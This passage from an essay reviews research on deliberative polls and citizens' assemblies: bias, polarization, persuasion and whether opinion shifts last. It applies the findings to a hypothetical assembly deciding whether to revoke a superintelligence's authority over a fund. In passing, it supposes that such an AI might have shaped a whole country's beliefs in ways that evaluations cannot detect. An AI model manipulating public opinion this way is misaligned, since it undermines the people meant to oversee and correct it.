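Sanders ended by suggesting that the organisers' outlook may influence participants. Liberal-minded academics tend to organise these events, and even if they try hard to be neutral, participants might pick up what a reasonable person is supposed to think. He proposed testing this by running otherwise identical events with a different ethos. His own paper contains evidence against a simple version of the idea, since an earlier EU-wide deliberative poll, which discussed Turkey's entry, had not made its participants more favourable to the EU.

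If the organisers' politics influenced the results, opinions should shift in the same direction at one event after another. The legal scholar Richard Posner suspected such influence, and described deliberative democracy as a "power grab by the articulate class". *Is Deliberation Neutral?* (Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger, 2010) looked for a consistent shift in 65 survey statements on which participants in deliberative polls in the United States, Britain, Australia and Denmark had significantly changed their views. Coders who did not know the hypotheses rated how liberal or conservative each statement was, and scored it on several other values. The researchers then checked whether these ratings predicted the direction of the change.

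Opinions showed no drift to the left or right (a correlation of 0.02). They moved modestly towards cosmopolitan positions, which look beyond national borders and favour cooperation with other countries (0.21). There were weaker signs of a drift towards egalitarian and collectivist positions. The cosmopolitan drift was stronger for statements about how the world works (0.43). Gastil and colleagues could use only statements on which opinion had changed, because only those were public, and their sample was too small to detect a slight political tilt.

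The later results from Dallas fit this pattern quite well. Republicans became much more sympathetic to immigrants and to international agreements, while Democrats became less supportive of expensive social programmes. An organiser with a simple left-wing agenda would have welcomed only the first shift. Europolis also fits, as its participants became more favourable to both immigrants and the EU.

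A drift in one direction doesn't prove bias, though. If people usually hear little from other countries, hearing foreign views fairly presented might well make them more cosmopolitan. Calling the drift a distortion would require knowing where unlimited reflection would have taken them, which nobody knows.

For the fund, the more relevant value is sustainability, which Gastil and colleagues define as ensuring the welfare of future generations. The correlation between this value and the change in opinion after deliberation was −0.13, which is not significant and, if anything, suggests a shift away from protecting future generations. This does not suggest that deliberation would automatically lead people to defend the fund against a raid, or that it would lead people who had meant to leave the fund alone to raid it.

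### Whether people's preferences follow from their reasons

Counting changes of mind misses people who deliberate well and keep their views. In *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023) instead use their Deliberative Reason Index to measure whether people who agree about the considerations also agree about what to do.

Members of a forum rate a list of statements about the issue and rank the policy options. In the example of the fund, one statement might be that the fund is already larger than later generations will need, and the options might be full revocation, partial revocation and no change. Researchers then calculate two correlations for every pair of members, one between their ratings of the statements and one between their rankings of the options. Both run from −1 for opposite answers to 1 for identical ones.

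Suppose two members' ratings correlate at 0.7 on the statements and 0.6 on the options. They largely agree about both the issue and the policy. A pair with −0.5 and −0.6 is just as consistent, because they disagree about both. But a pair with 0.7 and −0.4 agrees about the issue and disagrees about the policy. One of them may not have connected their reasons to a choice, or may have a motive the statements leave out. The index rises as the gap between the two correlations shrinks across all pairs.

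A forum can therefore score well without reaching a consensus. Unlike earlier tests of consistency, the method doesn't require researchers to decide beforehand which reason supports which option. They still have to choose the statements, and a list that omits an important consideration could make thoughtful people look inconsistent.

Niemeyer and colleagues applied the index to 19 deliberative forums and found that it rose in the vast majority. Group building, meaning early work that gets members used to the norms of deliberation, made the biggest difference and helped especially when the issue was complex. *How Deliberation Happens* also reports that on highly complex issues, reasoning may suffer if a forum is meant to influence policy directly.

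That last finding is troubling for revocation, because an assembly deciding whether to end a superintelligence's authority would face an extremely complex question with very high stakes. People often assume that high stakes make members more careful, which was part of Fishkin's explanation for the results in Dallas, but perhaps they also lead members to start defending positions and counting votes. Nineteen forums are too few to settle how several conditions interact, but the finding is a reason to spend the first weekend on how to deliberate, before discussing the AI.

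A high score does not rule out manipulation either. If every member accepted the same slanted account of the fund and drew the same conclusion from it, both correlations would approach 1 for every pair.

### What the comparison with a control group leaves out

Luskin and colleagues describe everything between the first questionnaire and the last as "one grand treatment", and a before-and-after survey measures its combined effect. In Europolis, deliberators answered the questions again when they arrived in Brussels. On all four measures of immigration and climate attitudes, more than half of the change between April and the end of the event had already taken place by then, so the organised discussion did not cause that part. Separating the effects of reading from those of talking requires a different kind of experiment.

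Repeating a poll also helps to test whether a few persuasive speakers or an unusual group of participants produced the result. Between 1996 and the early 2000s, participants in eight regional polls in the United States, chiefly in Texas, discussed how electric utilities should meet future energy needs. The polls used almost identical questionnaires but different samples, and the experts overlapped only in part. According to Luskin and colleagues, the results were broadly the same everywhere. This is good evidence that repeating a deliberative poll can produce the same result. It is weaker evidence that different organisers would get that result, because all eight polls followed the same format and electric utilities sponsored them.

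Automation could make the format even more uniform. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* examines whether an AI-assisted online moderator can produce some of the effects of face-to-face events, which would allow far more people to take part. Such a moderator would remove the differences between human moderators, but its own influence would be the same in every group, so comparing groups could not reveal it.

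Control groups have a similar limitation. In Dallas they ruled out the news as the cause of the change, but their members stayed at home. A weekend with a subtly slanted booklet would also have moved opinions further than staying at home did. To detect the slant, organisers would need to run a second weekend with a booklet written by people with a different outlook. And if an AI had spent years shaping what the whole country believed about the fund, both groups would start from those beliefs, and subtracting one group's change from the other's would not remove the AI's influence.

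## Experiments that separate information, discussion and group pressure

Researchers have to give different participants different parts of the procedure, preferably at random, to separate the effects of the booklet, the experts and the conversation. They seldom do, partly because organisers trying to report the public's considered view don't want to give half the sample a worse version of the event.

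A slanted briefing is the main danger to a test of revocation if people change their minds mostly while reading and listening. If they do so mostly in conversation, more depends on who sits at each table and how they treat one another.

### Changing the order of the topics: New Haven, 2002

In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues ran such an experiment without giving anyone a worse event. In March 2002, 132 residents of New Haven, Connecticut, and the surrounding towns spent a weekend discussing whether to expand the region's airport and whether towns should share the property-tax revenue from new businesses. The researchers randomly assigned participants to 16 small groups, then randomly chose eight groups to start with the airport and the other eight with revenue-sharing. The groups swapped topics on Saturday afternoon. Everyone answered the questionnaire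 at recruitment, after the first session and at the end of the weekend.

By the middle questionnaire, everybody had received the same booklet and had the same weeks to talk to friends and family. They differed only in which issue they had just discussed. If the formal sessions change opinions, people who had discussed revenue-sharing should have changed their views on it more than people who had discussed the airport.

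They had. On an index from −1 to 1, a positive score meant that a participant preferred voluntary or state-encouraged sharing to leaving each town in control of its own revenue:

| Groups | At recruitment | After the first session | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue-sharing first | −0.15 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Airport first | −0.07 | −0.09 | 0.23 |

The groups that started with the airport barely changed their views on revenue-sharing until they discussed it, and then they caught up with the groups that had discussed it first. Their knowledge followed the same pattern. After the first session, the share of correct answers about revenue-sharing had risen by 40 percentage points in the groups that had discussed it and by 6 points in the others, although this measure used only two questions.

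The sessions changed opinions about the airport much less. Support for expanding commercial flights rather than ending them fell by 0.17 in the groups that had discussed the airport and by 0.09 in those that had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither half changed its views much after that. Most of the change had apparently happened before the weekend, while people were reading the booklet and talking to people they knew.

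Farrar and colleagues think publicity explains the contrast. In the previous year the region's main newspaper had published 74 articles on airport expansion and mentioned revenue-sharing only seven times, so people had already heard most of the arguments about the airport. This is plausible, but comparing two issues can't establish it, because they differ in many other ways.

A demand to take power back from a superintelligence would receive enormous publicity. If the explanation is right, a weekend of deliberation would change opinions on it less than most deliberative polls do. A small change would be hard to interpret, because people might already be close to the view they would hold with full information, or a poor public debate might have entrenched them far from it.

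The New Haven sessions also affected whether a stable majority existed. Suppose an assembly can keep the AI's authority, limit it or revoke it. A third of the members rank the options as keep, limit, revoke. Another third rank them as limit, revoke, keep, and the rest as revoke, keep, limit. Two-thirds then prefer keeping to limiting, two-thirds prefer limiting to revoking, and two-thirds prefer revoking to keeping. If the members vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, the result depends entirely on which two they vote on first.

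Such a cycle cannot arise if everyone's preferences are "single-peaked", meaning that the options can be placed along a line so that each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. The line keep–limit–revoke fits the first two-thirds of the assembly, but not the members who want revocation and would rather do nothing than compromise. Farrar and colleagues measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a single line. On revenue-sharing, this share rose from 52% to 80%, and in each half of the sample most of the rise came when that half discussed the issue. On the airport, it rose only from 77% to 81%.

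People can therefore come to agree on what the choice is about while still disagreeing on what to choose. Such agreement is useful to an assembly that votes on several options in sequence, as the Irish one did. However, participants may just have picked up the order in which politicians usually arrange the options.

### A film with and without deliberation: Tanzania

The New Haven experiment isolated the formal sessions, but each session combined small-group talk with questions to a panel of experts, so it can't show which of the two mattered. *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse* (Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues, 2020) came closer to separating information from discussion. Tanzania had recently found natural gas worth roughly fifteen times its annual GDP, and the researchers surveyed 2,000 adults about what to do with the revenue. They invited some only to a meeting to watch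 a documentary about the gas. Others watched the same documentary and then took part in a two-day deliberative poll, in groups of about 15.

People who only watched the film learned about as much as those who deliberated, as far as a knowledge test could show. But only those who deliberated changed their opinions; the film alone had no detectable effect in any policy area the survey covered. Birdsall, Fishkin and colleagues (*How should Tanzania use its natural gas?*, 2017) also found no change among people in the same communities who had not deliberated, so the effect did not spread by word of mouth.

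This counts against the idea that people change their opinions only because they learn facts, since equal learning should then have produced equal change. It also suggests that sending every voter a good briefing would not substitute for an assembly. But the deliberators questioned experts as well as talking to one another, and a factual test would not measure whether a panel's arguments had persuaded them. The comparison is therefore between a film alone and a film followed by two days of conversation and expert answers.

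### Thinking before talking

Goodin and Niemeyer (2003), in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They studied a citizens' jury on an Australian environmental issue. In a citizens' jury, a small group of citizens hears evidence and then discusses it. The jurors' attitudes changed more during the information phase than during the formal discussion. Goodin and Niemeyer attribute much of this to "deliberation within", the silent weighing of arguments while listening and reading, and they suggest that supporters of deliberation overestimate the importance of discussion.

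Hughes and Pollard (2014), in *Changing hats*, treat this as a disagreement with Farrar and colleagues about what causes opinions to change. Part of the disagreement comes from how each study separates information from discussion. The New Haven sessions and the Tanzanian poll both included expert panels, whereas a juror who changes her mind while listening to an expert is in the information phase. Farrar's results would look the same if participants had changed their minds mainly during the panels and hardly at all in their small groups.

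The order of the phases also affects how much opinion change is attributed to each. In the jury, everyone received the information before the formal discussion, so any opinion that either phase could have changed would have changed in the first. Suppose 30 of 100 jurors would change their minds on hearing a certain argument from anyone. If a witness makes it on the first day, all 30 changes are attributed to the information phase, even if another juror would have made the same argument on the third day.

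It is harder to explain why information changed opinions in Australia but not in Tanzania. The jurors may have listened differently because they knew they would have to discuss the issue and explain themselves to others, while the Tanzanians who only watched the film had no discussion ahead of them. If the prospect of discussion changes opinions before anyone speaks, that would fit the early movement of opinion on the New Haven airport and the change in Europolis before the participants began their discussions in Brussels. Researchers could test this by telling half of an information-only group to expect a discussion and then measuring opinions before it starts.

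If this is right, an assembly needs both presentations and discussion, even when most opinions change during the presentations, and organisers can't judge the value of discussion by how many people change their minds during it.

Landemore and Mercier, in *Talking it out with others vs. deliberation within*, defend discussion using a psychological theory that human reasoning is mainly suited to exchanging arguments. A person thinking alone tends to find reasons for what she already believes, but she is fairly good at spotting flaws in other people's reasons. Niemeyer and colleagues start from a similar view, that people reason badly alone but not in groups. On this theory, discussion helps only if the members disagree, because people who all lean the same way have little reason to look for flaws.

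### Like-minded groups

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this worry central to *The Law of Group Polarization* (2002), where he predicted that deliberation would usually lead to polarization.

This can happen even if everybody is reasonable. Suppose five people lean towards revoking the AI's authority. Each knows two reasons for revocation that the others haven't thought of, and all five know the same single reason against it. After they share what they know, each has ten reasons for revocation and one against. Nobody has bullied or misled anyone, and each person has responded sensibly to new reasons, but the group has become more extreme because its members brought a narrow range of arguments to the discussion.

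In practice, this effect is hard to distinguish from that of social pressure, because both are strongest in a group that already leans one way.

David Schkade, Sunstein and Reid Hastie tested the prediction in two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. Small groups of residents, each drawn from one city, discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, and tried to agree on an answer. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007) reports that the Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, even in the opinions members gave privately. Differences within the groups shrank, and the two cities ended up further apart. The experiment shows that discussion can polarise people, but the researchers had deliberately made the groups like-minded.

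Two Finnish experiments used like-minded groups but added some of the safeguards of a mini-public. In *Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?* (2015), Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä had people discuss immigration with a facilitator and set rules. Participants hostile to immigration became more accepting of it, even when they talked only to others who shared their view. In *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (2019), Kim Strandberg, Staffan Himmelroos and Grönlund compared facilitated groups with groups that talked freely. Free discussion among like-minded people made their opinions more extreme, but facilitated discussion largely prevented this.

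### Measuring group pressure in real deliberative polls

Most mini-publics mix their members at random, so the more relevant question is what happens at a mixed table. Luskin and colleagues call the three patterns they looked for in 21 deliberative polls homogenization (convergence within a group), domination (movement towards the advantaged members' starting view) and polarization (movement towards the nearer extreme). With opinions on a scale from 0 to 1, they calculated the last of these as:

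polarization = (average after − average before) × side

Here "side" is 1 if the group started above 0.5 and −1 if it started below. A group whose support for revocation rises from 0.6 to 0.7 scores 0.1, while one that rises from 0.4 to 0.5 scores −0.1 because it moved towards the middle.

Over all groups and issues, the average polarization score was −0.022, a slight movement towards the middle. Five people in a group of 20 each moving 0.1 towards the middle would produce a slightly larger effect. The spread of views fell by an average of only 0.013. Both changes were small even though individuals moved by an average of 0.20. Advantaged and disadvantaged members moved towards each other, and the advantaged moved slightly further on gender, education and income taken separately.

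How reassuring this is depends on an assumption about what would have happened if everyone had weighed the arguments fairly. Luskin and colleagues reason that in everyday life, like-minded friends and partisan media make some opinions too extreme, while inattention leaves others too close to neutral. They assume that these influences are about equally strong, so fair deliberation would correct both and make roughly half of the groups more extreme and half more moderate. This is close to what they observed.

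But if partisan media had already made most groups too extreme, fair deliberation might make only 30% of them more extreme, and group pressure would account for a good deal of the 45% that actually became so. Luskin and colleagues allow that there may be a slight imbalance in this direction. Nobody can check, because that would require knowing everyone's full-consideration attitude.

The Tanzanian experiment tested group pressure more directly. Sandefur and colleagues assigned people to groups at random, so some groups started with a majority on one side and others with a majority on the other. The starting majority did not affect how individuals changed their opinions, and neither did the views of the men, the wealthier members or the facilitator, whom the researchers also assigned at random. The researchers contrast this with an earlier study of discussions about oil revenue in São Tomé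 and Príncipe, where the group leaders largely determined the results. In Tanzania the facilitators had instructions to stay in the background and not to seek a vote or a consensus.

*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of eighty papers that found a roughly even split between those reporting more polarisation after deliberation and those reporting less. Differences in design could explain much of this split. Besides the absence of a joint decision, Luskin and colleagues point to two features of deliberative polls that ought to limit group pressure. Organisers discourage shows of hands and other public statements of where people stand, and assigning a random sample to tables at random gives each table a wide range of people and arguments.

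A citizens' assembly on revocation could copy both, but its members might still have to agree on recommendations. Organisers could therefore ask members for their individual opinions in confidence before drafting starts. If support for revocation then shifted sharply during drafting, with no new evidence, organisers would have reason to suspect pressure.

### Persuasion by other participants

Participants can influence one another even when studies find little group pressure on average. Westwood (2015), in *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, examined who said what to whom, using data from an online deliberative poll held in January 2004, before that year's American presidential primaries. The 264 participants, in 15 groups, discussed Iraq, trade and the economy for five hours in total. They could hear but not see one another, which removed some signs of status. Software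 and human coders picked out 2,332 relevant statements and recorded whom each one addressed and how well the speaker justified it.

People gave reasons more often when they spoke to a particular person. Nearly 90% of these statements contained some justification, compared with 69% of those addressed to the whole group. Justified statements also seemed to be persuasive. A participant's opinion moved 0.2 to 0.3 points in the liberal direction on a five-point scale for each one received from a more liberal member. Statements from more conservative members had a smaller effect in the other direction, 0.06 to 0.10 points, on three of the four issues. Gains in knowledge had no detectable effect.

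Some of this pattern could arise without any persuasion. A participant who starts at the conservative end of the scale will mostly hear from more liberal people, and can move only in the liberal direction. Westwood's analysis accounted for how far each person started from the group's middle opinion, but not for which side they started on. He also didn't randomly assign who addressed whom, so group members may have chosen to engage those who already sounded unsure.

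Goyal and colleagues have stronger evidence that participants influence each other. They studied 617 students and other participants from 38 American colleges, who discussed political, climate and economic reforms online in 116 randomly formed groups. A language model rated 6,232 statements for whether they supported the proposal, justified the speaker's view or added anything new. It scored support from 0 (opposed) to 2 (in favour). Groups whose statements averaged one point higher on support moved 1.6 points further towards the proposal on a scale from 0 to 10.

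That could mean that people who had already changed their minds spoke up for their new view. So the researchers also looked separately at participants who had said nothing on the topic, and the corresponding figure was still 1.2 points. Because these participants had been randomly assigned to their groups, what they heard most likely affected them, though the influence could have been the arguments or just the apparent popularity of one side.

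The link was stronger in groups that justified their views more, but not in groups that introduced more new ideas. Goyal and colleagues conclude that people change their opinions by selectively taking up well-reasoned arguments. Their measure doesn't quite support this, because the model rated justification by whether a statement included "examples or anecdotes to support the speaker's point". A moving but unrepresentative story could therefore score higher than a sound general argument. The finding may partly reflect the power of stories, which would make it less reassuring about the risk of manipulation.

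Influence of this kind is compatible with the small averages that Luskin and colleagues found. The effects of a persuasive supporter of revocation at one table and a persuasive opponent at another can cancel out in the average. Their influence still makes the result less reliable, because members of the same table no longer form their opinions independently.

Suppose 10% of the variation in final opinions lies between tables rather than within them. With tables of 13, this multiplies the sampling variance by 1 + 12 × 0.1, or 2.2, so a sample of 526 people gives as much information as about 240 independent people. In the earlier example, where 55% of the public would favour revocation, the risk that most of the sample opposes it rises from about one in a hundred to about one in seventeen. Using more, smaller tables would reduce this risk. Moving people between tables would too, as long as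 the same few speakers didn't persuade everyone.

### Whether people change places

Averages can also hide what happens to individuals. The spread of opinion falls if everybody moves a little towards the middle, even though the people who were most in favour at the start are still the most in favour at the end. It may fall by the same amount if supporters become doubters and doubters become supporters. Goyal and colleagues call this reshuffling "opinion mixing" and think it is better evidence of reconsideration, because conformity would tend to pull people together without changing their order.

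They measured it with Kendall's rank correlation, which compares every pair of participants and subtracts the share of pairs that swap order from the share that keep it. The score is 1 if nobody changes places and about 0 if the second set of answers is unrelated to the first.

They applied it to two large online deliberative polls run with the technology company Meta. In the 2022 event, 6,342 people from 32 countries deliberated, and 6,101 others answered the questionnaire twice without deliberating. The median score across the 71 questions was 0.25 for deliberators and 0.30 for the control group, which means that about 62% of pairs of deliberators kept their order, compared with about 65% of pairs in the control group. The order changed more among deliberators on 69 of the 71 questions. A second event in 2023 produced a similar difference.

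The effect is therefore very consistent but small, and most of the reshuffling happened without any deliberation. As in Converse's surveys, many people gave different answers on different occasions for no obvious reason. More reshuffling also doesn't always mean more thought. If deliberation left some participants tired or confused, they would answer more randomly, which would also lower the score.

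In the control group, answering the questionnaire again reduced the spread of opinion on 69 of the 71 questions. Among the deliberators, the spread fell on 43 questions and rose on 28. Opinions converged on more questions in the control group, so organisers who looked only at the deliberators might wrongly conclude that discussion tends to bring people together.

### Accepting costs now for benefits later

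None of this shows whether deliberation helps people resist temptation. The nearest evidence comes from choices between present and future benefits. Tanzania, for example, had to decide how much of its gas revenue to spend soon and how much to save, a choice similar to the invented dispute over the fund.

Tanzanians strongly preferred to spend the gas revenue, mainly on health and education. Deliberation reinforced this preference, and Sandefur and colleagues conclude that the preference did not come from ignorance or a failure to think through the consequences. The deliberators also became more cautious about how the government should manage the money. They gave more support to independent oversight and limits on government borrowing, and moved further towards selling gas abroad instead of subsidising fuel at home. Opinion had been mixed on paying the revenue directly to households, and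 support for this fell dramatically.

Of the proposals for the fund, paying each household 4,000 looks most like the direct payments that Tanzanians turned against, while spending on hospitals might gain support. In a poor country, schools and clinics can benefit later generations as much as savings would, and those generations may well be richer anyway, so it would be wrong to call increased support for such spending a failure of self-control. Daniel had a similar reason for wanting to spend. The fall in support for direct payments brought the deliberators closer to the opinions of Tanzania's elites, which they may have picked up from the experts, so it isn't clear evidence of foresight.

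Elsewhere, deliberation has made people more willing to accept costs. Hughes and Pollard report that in the Texas energy polls, the share of participants willing to pay more for electricity to support wind power rose by about 30%. In a politically conservative American state, residents who discussed the public budget recommended higher taxes to preserve existing programmes. But both groups would have received much of the benefit themselves, and soon. Michael MacKenzie and Didier Caluwaerts tested support for longer-term policies more directly in *Paying for the future* (2021), an experiment on climate policy, and found that deliberation increased support for measures with costs now and benefits later.

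Research on cooperation suggests why the results might differ. Hughes and Pollard describe experiments in which each person gains by being selfish but everyone does better if all cooperate. Face-to-face talk was the most effective way to get people to cooperate. It lets them show that they can be trusted and encourages them to think of the group's interest as their own. Future generations can't take part in the conversation, so this stronger concern for the group might not extend to them. In a recession, that concern might even make members more determined to use the fund to help one another.

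### Testing deliberation against a known impulse

None of these studies gave people a known impulse and then checked whether deliberation removed it. In Tanzania, for example, nobody knows how much of the wish to spend was temptation to begin with, so it is unclear whether deliberation should have reduced it.

Researchers could create the temptation in an experiment by asking people how to divide a real sum of money between themselves and a later group of participants. A month later, they would remind everyone of the decision and let them revise it. To strengthen the temptation for a randomly chosen half, they would put the cash on the table in front of them. If 70% of this half now want to keep the money for themselves, compared with 40% of the rest, the 30-point difference is the effect of the added temptation. Both halves would then deliberate and answer again. Deliberation has removed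 most of the effect if the figures are then 45% and 40%, and almost none of it if they are 68% and 40%.

The researchers would have to keep the two halves in separate groups. Otherwise the tempted participants might persuade the others, and the difference could disappear because both halves had reached 70%. A real electorate in a recession has no separate half that is free of the temptation. An assembly drawn from it would contain the same mixture of motives as the public, and the temptation would last for months or years rather than an afternoon.

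## Follow-up surveys: whether the new opinions last

If deliberation brings out what people think on reflection, their new opinions ought to last after they go home, but researchers seldom check whether they do. The fullest follow-up survey, of participants in America in One Room, found that most of the change in their policy views had disappeared within a year.

### America in One Room, ten months later

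After the weekend in Dallas, Fishkin and colleagues surveyed the participants and the control group three more times: once in July 2020, once shortly before that November's presidential election, and once just after it. Only the July survey repeated the policy questions, so the evidence on policy opinions covers only the first ten months.

To follow opinion as a whole, they built a score from the 26 extremely polarised proposals. They reversed the answers where necessary, so that 0 was always the most liberal answer and 10 the most conservative, and then averaged each person's 26 answers. These are the participants' average scores:

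| Issue | Before | End of the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

Two-thirds of the overall shift had disappeared by July. That shift had been small because a move to the right on the economy partly cancelled the moves to the left on immigration and foreign policy. The large shifts on these issues also faded, with about 70% of the change on immigration gone and about 85% of the change on foreign policy and the economy.

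Views on health care hardly reverted. That might be a lasting effect of the weekend, but a pandemic had begun in the meantime and could have changed anyone's views on health care. The control group is meant to distinguish between these explanations. In July, the participants' overall score still differed significantly from their starting score, by 0.09, but the long-term effect appeared to "wash out" when Fishkin and colleagues compared this change with the control group's. *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement*, a summary from Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law, contradicts the original article by describing the remaining differences as significant compared with the control group.

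In PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), an account for a general audience, the researchers say that participants' warmer feelings toward the other party had mostly faded, as had the changes in their policy views.

### The vote a year later

In the October survey, by contrast, 59.5% of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, a gap of 28.2 points. In the control group the gap was 3.8 points, close to the actual election result. It is odd that the weekend had no lasting effect on participants' policy opinions but such a large one on their votes, since political scientists usually find votes harder to change.

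One possible explanation is that Trump supporters dropped out of the participant group. By October, 463 of the 523 participants and 710 of the 844 people in the control group were still answering. The gap would still have been about 25 points if the 60 missing participants had split as the control group did, and about 13 if all 60 had backed Trump. Fishkin and colleagues also compared the make-up of the two groups at each survey, and the differences barely changed. This check relies on traits measured at the start, so it would not detect people leaving because of something that happened later. Even so, dropout is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

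The groups' initial differences are a bigger problem. Before the weekend, the participants' average policy score was already 0.33 points more liberal than the control group's, a gap larger than the shift the weekend produced. In October, the participant group had about 3 percentage points more Democrats and 5 fewer Republicans. If they all voted for their own party, this imbalance alone would account for 8 points, or a third, of the difference between the groups.

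Fishkin and colleagues dealt with this by statistically modelling the control group's votes from what they knew about each person at the start, including party, policy score and opinion of both candidates. They then used the model to predict the participants' votes. It worked well for most participants, but those who had started with policy scores between 3 and 5, slightly left of the midpoint, favoured Biden more than it predicted. So the weekend probably affected some votes, though by less than the raw gap suggests.

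The researchers' explanation is a "civic awakening", in which deliberation made people with mildly left-wing views engaged enough to vote on them. Many people in this middle group had paid little attention to politics. After the weekend they followed the campaign more closely than similar people in the control group, and were more likely to think their own political opinions were worth listening to. By July more of them also knew which party controlled each house of Congress. They must have learned this after the weekend, because participants had not improved on those questions by the end of it.

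The explanation accounts better for whether people voted than for whom they chose. Fishkin and colleagues estimate that closer attention to the campaign raised the intention to vote by about 2.5 points. None of their three measures of engagement had a clear effect on the intention to vote for Biden. The shift in policy views over the weekend did, but it raised that intention by only about 2 points, or 5 in the middle group, which leaves most of the gap between the candidates unexplained.

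They also report that policy scores predicted the participants' votes more strongly than the control group's. The participants' choices fitted their views better, which is a modest sign of more considered voting. They say this link grew stronger over the year, but the increase is well within the margin of error.

### Denmark and Hungary

The follow-up to the Danish poll on the euro came sooner, about three months after the event. *Deliberativt demokrati og den nationale folkehøring om euroen* (Andersen and Hansen 2002) reports that 355 of the 364 participants answered again. By then Denmark had held its referendum and rejected the euro.

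One of the central questions was whether joining the euro would damage the Danish welfare model. On a scale from 0 to 100, average agreement was 35 at recruitment, 45 when participants arrived, 43 when they left and 39 three months later, by which time about half of the increase had disappeared. Average agreement that the euro would help Danish business was 72, 69, 74 and 69 at the same four points. Both final figures match those from a separate sample of about 1,000 Danes whom the researchers interviewed around the time of the event.

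The participants also became less certain and then regained their certainty. The share who neither agreed nor disagreed that the euro would help business rose from 5% to 17% by the end of the weekend, then fell to 2% three months later. Voters in a referendum have to pick a side, so the vote may explain this fall better than forgetting does. Participants also changed their minds at least as often in ordinary life as they had during the weekend. On the welfare question, 10% switched sides between arriving and leaving, and 13% switched in the next three months.

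A Hungarian poll allows a better comparison over a longer period. In June 2008, 108 residents of the Kaposvár district spent a weekend discussing unemployment and the European Union. In August 2009, Lengyel, Göncz and Vépy-Schlemmer questioned 90 of them again, along with 96 people who had shown interest in the event but not attended (*Temporary and Lasting Effects of a Deliberative Event*, 2015). This control group is more like the participants than a sample of the general public would be.

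Some large shifts in opinion had mostly or entirely reversed a year later. The share who thought the government had a duty to provide jobs for everyone fell from 38% to 17% over the weekend, but was 43% a year later. Support for paying benefits to everyone in need rose from 53% to 80%, then fell to 59%. Opinion shifted on half of the 20 questions immediately after the event, but Lengyel and colleagues attribute a lasting difference to it on only two. They counted changes as significant at the 10% level, and chance alone would produce about two such results in 20 questions. However, one of the two, on how much tax the EU should distribute, also passed a much stricter test.

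The other was on opening up the market. The financial crisis hit Hungary between the two surveys, and the control group became more reluctant to support an open market. The participants ended the year about where they had started. Deliberation may have kept their views steady under the pressure of a recession, which is the effect we would want it to have in a test of revocation. But this is one question put to fewer than 200 people, and the participants' new sympathy for the unemployed did not last through the same crisis.

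People who changed their answers most over the weekend were also furthest from their original answers a year later. This could happen even without deep, lasting changes of opinion, because both comparisons use the same first questionnaire. Someone who filled it in carelessly would seem to have changed a lot both times.

### The Dublin juries

Not every follow-up found that opinions went back. In *Participation Bias, Durable Opinion Shifts and Sabotage through Withdrawal in Citizens' Juries*, French and Laver (2009) found that changes of opinion lasted after citizens' juries in Dublin on whether to burn the city's waste. The political scientist Michael Laver and his colleagues at Trinity College had organised the juries. The Irish Examiner's *Citizens’ jury brings in its verdict* describes one in which 56 people spent most of a Sunday hearing experts for and against incineration. A research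 institute had selected them to resemble the local electorate. They had to reach a consensus, and decided against incineration.

A local incinerator is more concrete than European integration, so people may find it easier to remember why they changed their minds about it. The joint verdict may also have made the difference. People who have publicly agreed to a conclusion have a reason to stand by it later, even if the arguments no longer convince them. If so, opinions formed in a citizens' assembly could last longer than those formed in a deliberative poll without being any better considered.

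French and Laver's other two findings concern who takes part. People who agree to participate differ from those who don't, and people who withdraw can change the result, whether or not they withdraw as a tactic. The first problem appeared on a small scale in the Danish poll, where supporters of the euro made up 45% of participants but 39% of voters, and undecided people made up 18% of participants but 24% of voters.

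Participants who drop out can also produce a change of opinion that looks durable. Suppose a jury of 56 is evenly split over incineration, and six supporters leave before the verdict. Support falls from 50% to 44% although nobody has changed their mind. If researchers return a year later to only the 50 who stayed, and their views are the same, support will still be 44%. To avoid mistaking this for a lasting change of opinion, researchers have to compare each person's answers with their earlier ones and report how the people who left had answered at the start.

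### Two ways to read a reversion

Fishkin and colleagues say that it would not matter much for public consultation if participants later returned to their earlier opinions. The purpose of consultation is to find out what people think when the issues are fresh and they have engaged with the competing arguments. Afterwards, they say, memories fade, and people return to their usual friends and media and hear one side of the story in the news. Lengyel and colleagues likewise think these events are mainly useful for decisions made soon afterwards.

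This reply treats reversion as the loss of a considered opinion, and that view has some merit. A student who follows a proof on Monday may forget it by Friday and return to her first guess, but her Monday answer is still the better one. The Dallas participants went home to an unusually bitter election campaign, which could easily have made them forget what they had learned about the other side's reasons.

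On the other reading, the opinions people held at the end of the weekend were a passing effect of the event. They had spent three days in good company, being listened to, and they answered the questionnaire in that mood. When the mood wore off, their real views returned. Warmth towards the other party faded along with the changes in people's policy views, which fits this reading, but a hostile campaign could also have undone both.

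In Kaposvár, participants still knew more a year later about matters such as the rules on benefits, even though most of their new opinions had gone. Lengyel and colleagues cite a similar result from the later Danish research, in which participants "reverted somewhat" in their opinions but kept their gains in knowledge. So forgetting the facts can't fully explain why opinions reverted. Participants might still have forgotten the arguments that connected those facts to a policy, which a factual quiz would not detect.

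A government may not need to decide between the two readings when it takes ordinary policy advice. If it raises the minimum wage on the advice of a deliberative poll and the advice turns out badly, it can lower the wage again. But suppose an assembly considers a proposal to revoke the AI's authority and pay out the whole fund at once, and support among its members is 45% before they meet, 55% when they finish and 45% ten months later. Refusing the proposal would be a false rejection if considered opinion has eroded, but if the event created a temporary majority, accepting it would be a false confirmation and nobody could get the money back.

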